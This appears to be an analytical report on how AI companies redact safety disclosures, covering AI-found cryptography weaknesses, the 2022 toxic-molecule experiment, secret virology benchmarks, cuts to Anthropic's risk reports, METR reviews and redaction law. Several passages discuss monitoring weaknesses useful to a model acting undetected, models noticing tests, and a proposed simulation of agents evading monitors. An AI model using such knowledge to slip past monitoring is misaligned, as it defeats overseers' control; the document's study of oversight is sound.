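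People can act on a vague warning only if they trust whoever issues it, and the agency that knew the most about these weaknesses also had a reason to want some of them left unfixed. To its credit, it urged everyone to fix them, but readers could not check whether it had left anything out.

A pause would also deprive defenders of information about how far the weakness extends. Some experts estimate that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the leading American ones. That estimate concerns general ability, and the gap in cryptography may differ. If it is the same, a rival could match an October discovery in January, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own systems.

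Knodel argues that speculation threatened trust in secure communication more than the weaknesses did, and that journalists and commentators should have waited for Anthropic's disclosure and the review group's assessment. Her case is strong for the lattice results, because the rumours were frightening, the results had no practical effect, and the experts who had read them said so as soon as they appeared.

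Her argument is less convincing for the weaknesses that the government announced on 2 December. No published paper or independent assessment was coming, so waiting would not have helped anyone decide which systems to replace. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the closest thing to an outside opinion. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat. People learned from this that the warning was real, but not how hard the attack was or what it affected.

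The review group could have filled much of that gap. Its members could have read the findings in confidence, as they had with the lattice papers, and published a rough estimate of the resources an attack would require and a list of methods that were safe for now, without explaining the attack. More readers would have raised the risk of a leak, but a handful of specialists would have added little to the number of people at two companies and in two governments who already knew.

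VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. Haste may therefore have caused the poor coordination as much as secrecy did, and some of the confusion could have been avoided without revealing more about the weaknesses.

### What rivals learned

Even though the announcements omitted the methods, a rival could learn from them that some encryption in current use has a mathematical weakness, that an AI model can find it, and that the lattice standards do not share it. The companies also said that each had found weaknesses separately, which would encourage a rival because a result that two teams reach within a short time is unlikely to depend on extraordinary luck. The press then supplied the probable family and the approximate dates.

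It is unclear how independent the two discoveries were. If OpenAI began after hearing that Anthropic had succeeded, its result shows how much a laboratory can do once it knows a solution exists. If OpenAI had not heard, any group with a similar model could probably have found the weakness, and the announcement revealed less.

For a rival AI company, the most valuable part of the announcement may have been its hint about where to spend computing power. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on each of its July attacks. If the December weaknesses cost a similar amount to find, a well-funded laboratory could search all the main families of encryption without the hint, and the announcement would save it only some money and time. Knowing the right family would be much more useful if finding the weaknesses took far more computing.

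The effect on attackers is not yet known. No one has publicly reported any use of the weaknesses, but only days have passed since the warning, and an intelligence service that rebuilt the attack would keep quiet. The first public sign that someone has rebuilt it is more likely to be a paper from an academic or another AI company.

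## Redaction in AI safety reports and misuse studies

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had only a few mathematical findings to withhold. AI companies also redact much longer documents, the reports in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These redactions may keep useful details from attackers, but they can also remove evidence that outsiders need to judge a company's argument. Studies of misuse raise the same problem on a smaller scale, and the usual example is still one from 2022.

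### Forty thousand toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to design drugs. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, the company's researchers had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including some known nerve agents and others it predicted to be more toxic.

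The team published the idea, the time it took and the number of results, but withheld the molecules and some details of the method. Nobody made the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. Urbina told The Verge that year that the team wanted to address the problem early, because if they could do this, an adversary might already be thinking about it. The team also acknowledged in the paper that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

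In Bostrom's terms, Urbina and colleagues removed the data and published the idea. Removing the data probably made little difference to a skilled chemist with similar software, who could produce another list of molecules. It may have made more difference to someone with a laboratory but no experience with such software, though that person would still have had to make a molecule from the list, which is the hard part. A very wide audience learned from the press coverage that drug-design software could be misused in this way.

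Urbina and colleagues had not thought about misuse of their software until they received the conference invitation. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, had already urged research leaders to review possible consequences earlier in a project. It did so in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which followed OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. With an earlier review, Urbina and colleagues could have decided whether to run the experiment at all, instead of only how much of it to publish.

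### Tests with secret questions

People who test AI models for dangerous knowledge have to decide whether to publish the test. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of expert virologists, while experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The team published these scores but not the full set of questions.

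Keeping the questions and answers secret withholds information that could help someone do harm. It also helps keep the scores meaningful, because models would learn them in training if they were on the public internet. This second benefit would remain even if every question were harmless. However, most readers cannot check whether the marked answers are correct, or how closely the questions resemble the work an attacker would have to do. AI companies can still run the test on their own models, and several have reported their scores.

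Anthropic withheld test questions and other information when it assessed the chemical and biological risks of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with the company overall, but objected that its assessment relied largely on subjective evidence and that it had disclosed no independent evaluation of the non-public information. The review called for an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. It based this proposal on a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, about a recent Anthropic risk report.

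### What Anthropic cut from its August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes, automating AI research or helping people make biological or chemical weapons. The cuts affect a small part of its 186 pages. The table lists three of them, along with the main cuts from the company's first such report, in 2025. The last two columns are judgements about who could use the missing text and what other readers lose.

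| What Anthropic cut | Who could use it | What other readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI use inside the company (2026) | A model or an employee trying to avoid detection | Evidence of how far to trust the monitoring |
| Caveats on six of ten security controls (2026) | Hackers | Knowledge of which protections are weak |
| The whole account of one incident (2026) | Unclear | Evidence about how the company's models behave |
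| Details of how it trains models and filters their data (2025) | Competitors | Evidence of whether findings about one model apply to the next |

Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from its report that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The company gave much the same reasons in its early 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6.

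The August report adds a less familiar reason for redaction. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, Anthropic left out the weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data. The company is therefore trying to keep the information from future AI models as well as from people. A description of what developers fail to notice would be very useful to a model that wanted to act undetected.

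Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information it finds later, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed with their biology models. Anthropic's models work inside the company and can read internal documents, so they might find the text there. Keeping it off the public internet should still help against models from other developers, and against people who would copy the weaknesses into a prompt.

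The cut to the list of security controls probably protects less than it seems to. An attacker picking one of the ten controls at random would have a 60% chance of choosing one with a caveat, so having the missing list would save only a few wrong guesses. The caveats themselves could save much more work if they describe where a control fails, since that kind of hint helped AI agents most in Liu and colleagues' tests.

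### Outside reviewers who saw the full text

METR has read unredacted versions of several of these reports. For the 2025 report, Anthropic asked it to judge the cuts as well as the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria:

- the nature and extent of the cuts;
- whether the published reasons for them are sound;
- whether they strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency;
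- whether any of them matter to METR's own disagreements with the report.

METR found the cuts small and, on balance, justified. It also confirmed that the public version marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be sure that Anthropic had not removed text elsewhere. METR suggested one change. The argument for the report's conclusions depended partly on how much Anthropic's models had changed from one generation to the next, and Anthropic had cut that information. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate of the difference in effective computing power, but did not give the figure.

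The Opus 4.6 report had five cuts, each explained in a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. The reviewers would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". They thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

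These two reviews suggest that Anthropic mostly cut what it said it was cutting. They are useful evidence because METR criticised the reports on other grounds. For example, it found significant problems with the reasoning about Opus 4.6, including too little attention to whether the model could tell when it was being tested.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms because Anthropic has since announced more access for independent evaluators.

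Such a veto lets a company redact the review as well as the report. Sato, a METR employee, listed what was missing from the public version of a METR report on an OpenAI model, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR now puts a short statement about redactions at the top of such reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers have to trust METR about this, but METR has much less to gain from a flattering report than the companies do.

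### A hazard, a trade secret or an embarrassment

Readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it hides a security weakness, a training method that a rival would copy, or an embarrassing mistake. A company that wants to hide a mistake will naturally describe it as a security risk or a trade secret. A company should hide a real hazard for as long as it remains dangerous. It can reasonably keep a trade secret from competitors while showing it to a regulator, but it should publish an embarrassing mistake.

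Readers can tell little about what a redacted report leaves out, as the incident that Anthropic removed from the August report shows. Before publication, the company gave a copy of its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model took 24 minutes. The model judged the incident to be among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. It argued that the company could have published an account without the sensitive details, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

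Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but left the incident out. The model is not an independent reviewer, as it acknowledged, and its judgement may be wrong. But if the model was right that a less detailed account would have been safe, neither danger nor commercial secrecy can explain why Anthropic removed the whole incident, though lack of time might. A human reviewer could read the passage and settle within an afternoon whether the model was right.

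Some evidence suggests that Anthropic does not cut everything that embarrasses it. The same report discloses that for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 outside contractors. The company also raised its February estimate of the resulting risk from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was reassured by how many mistakes the company chose to reveal, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

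The disclosures are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic had already closed the gap in its filters before describing it, but the weaknesses it removed from the section on monitoring may still have been open. A careful company would publish problems it had fixed and hide those that someone could still exploit, but so would a company worried about its reputation, because fixed problems are less embarrassing. Readers could tell the two apart only by seeing whether the company publishes the hidden weaknesses once it has fixed them.

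Anthropic already makes that kind of promise for software flaws. It could do the same for its own reports by setting a review date for each redaction and publishing a cryptographic hash of the removed text. If the text is very short, such as a single number, Anthropic would need to add random characters before hashing it so that nobody could find it by testing guesses against the hash.

Even if a company labeled every redaction perfectly, the labels would not show what it had left out of the report from the start. While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR learned from private correspondence that one set of experiments had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse on them than reported. It also learned that an automated check had failed on 4% of training environments, though Anthropic then had people look at those. The report did not mark this information as redacted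 because it had never been in the text. METR included the information in its own review, but did not assess whether Anthropic's report should have included everything Anthropic had shared privately.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, made a similar complaint in a letter to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models misbehaved. The company had assured him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim while the company withheld the logs. The logs might contain dangerous material, such as working attacks on other people's computers, but a vetted reviewer could read them and publish a verdict.

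Anthropic still has much control over how its risk reports are reviewed. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The trust had not requested one when the August report appeared. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, welcomes risk reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

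### Legal limits on redaction

Lawmakers have begun to restrict what companies may redact. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own rules on redaction. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

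| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted reasons for a cut | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, or information that other laws protect | Keeping safeguards effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
| What the public must be told | The character of the cut and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | No explanation required | For each model, a summary of the risk results and the safeguards |
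| What happens to the full text | The company keeps it for five years | The company keeps it while the model is in use and for five more years, and state officials can ask to see it | The company gives it to the EU's AI Office |

None of these rules allows a company to redact a passage because it is embarrassing. They differ mainly in who can catch a company that does so and cites a permitted reason instead. The European code is the strictest because officials receive the full text without having to ask, except for anything national security law requires the company to remove. It calls for a public version only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In California, readers get an explanation of each cut, but the law does not require companies to routinely send the original to anyone who could check that explanation.

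According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, large developers must confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These private submissions are also summaries written by the companies.

The permitted reasons can also be disputed. METR found that one of the "intellectual property" cuts in the Opus 4.6 report covered information that was only commercially sensitive. The European wording would clearly allow such a cut, but a Californian court might have to decide whether the information was a trade secret. The Californian rule also applies only to documents that a company publishes to comply with the law, so it may not cover every cut in a report that includes more than the law requires. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which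 a company might violate if its cuts made the remaining text misleading.

### Publishing risk models with the dangerous parts removed

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should publish more. Their organisation, SaferAI, rated the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under one criterion, companies should publish their risk models, which trace step by step how a danger could lead to harm, and remove only potentially dangerous information.

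The companies' overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for risk identification, the part of the rating that includes risk models. A company that matched the best score on every criterion in that part would have reached only 47%. The ratings cover what companies committed to in their frameworks, not what they did in practice, and scoring involved some subjective judgement.

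Redaction explains little of the low scores. Stelling and colleagues attribute them mostly to missing or vague commitments, such as promises to develop safeguards later or to act "as appropriate", so many of the details that outsiders want were never in the documents. Strict rules on redaction could make this worse if companies respond by writing less down.

The structure of a risk model can itself help an attacker, which makes the criterion harder to meet. If a model shows which step stops most attempts, attackers can use it to work out what to look for. Companies can reduce this danger by publishing estimates only for broad steps, as Righetti did for bioterrorism. Outsiders could then still challenge the estimates, which is the main reason they need a risk model.

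### Whether the cuts prevent any harm

Nobody appears to have measured how much uplift these redactions prevent. METR has instead reviewed how much the public would learn from the missing text. The laboratory and written trials described earlier compare people with and without an AI model, not readers of full and redacted reports. Nobody has tested Urbina and colleagues' decision this way either, and a trial that gave people the list of toxic molecules would be indefensible.

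The redactions about monitoring would be much easier to test. A company could ask AI agents in a closed simulation to do something forbidden, then count how often its monitoring missed the attempt. One group of agents would have no report, another the redacted public version and a third the full text. Suppose the monitoring missed 5% of attempts by agents with no report, 10% with the public version and 30% with the full text. The full text would raise the miss rate by 25 percentage points and the public version by 5, so the redaction would remove 80% of the uplift.

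According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This suggests that a skilled person with access can find such weaknesses without a list of them, though it does not show how much a list would speed up the search. A company could publish the percentages from a full test without revealing the weaknesses, but it would need an outside reviewer to confirm the figures.
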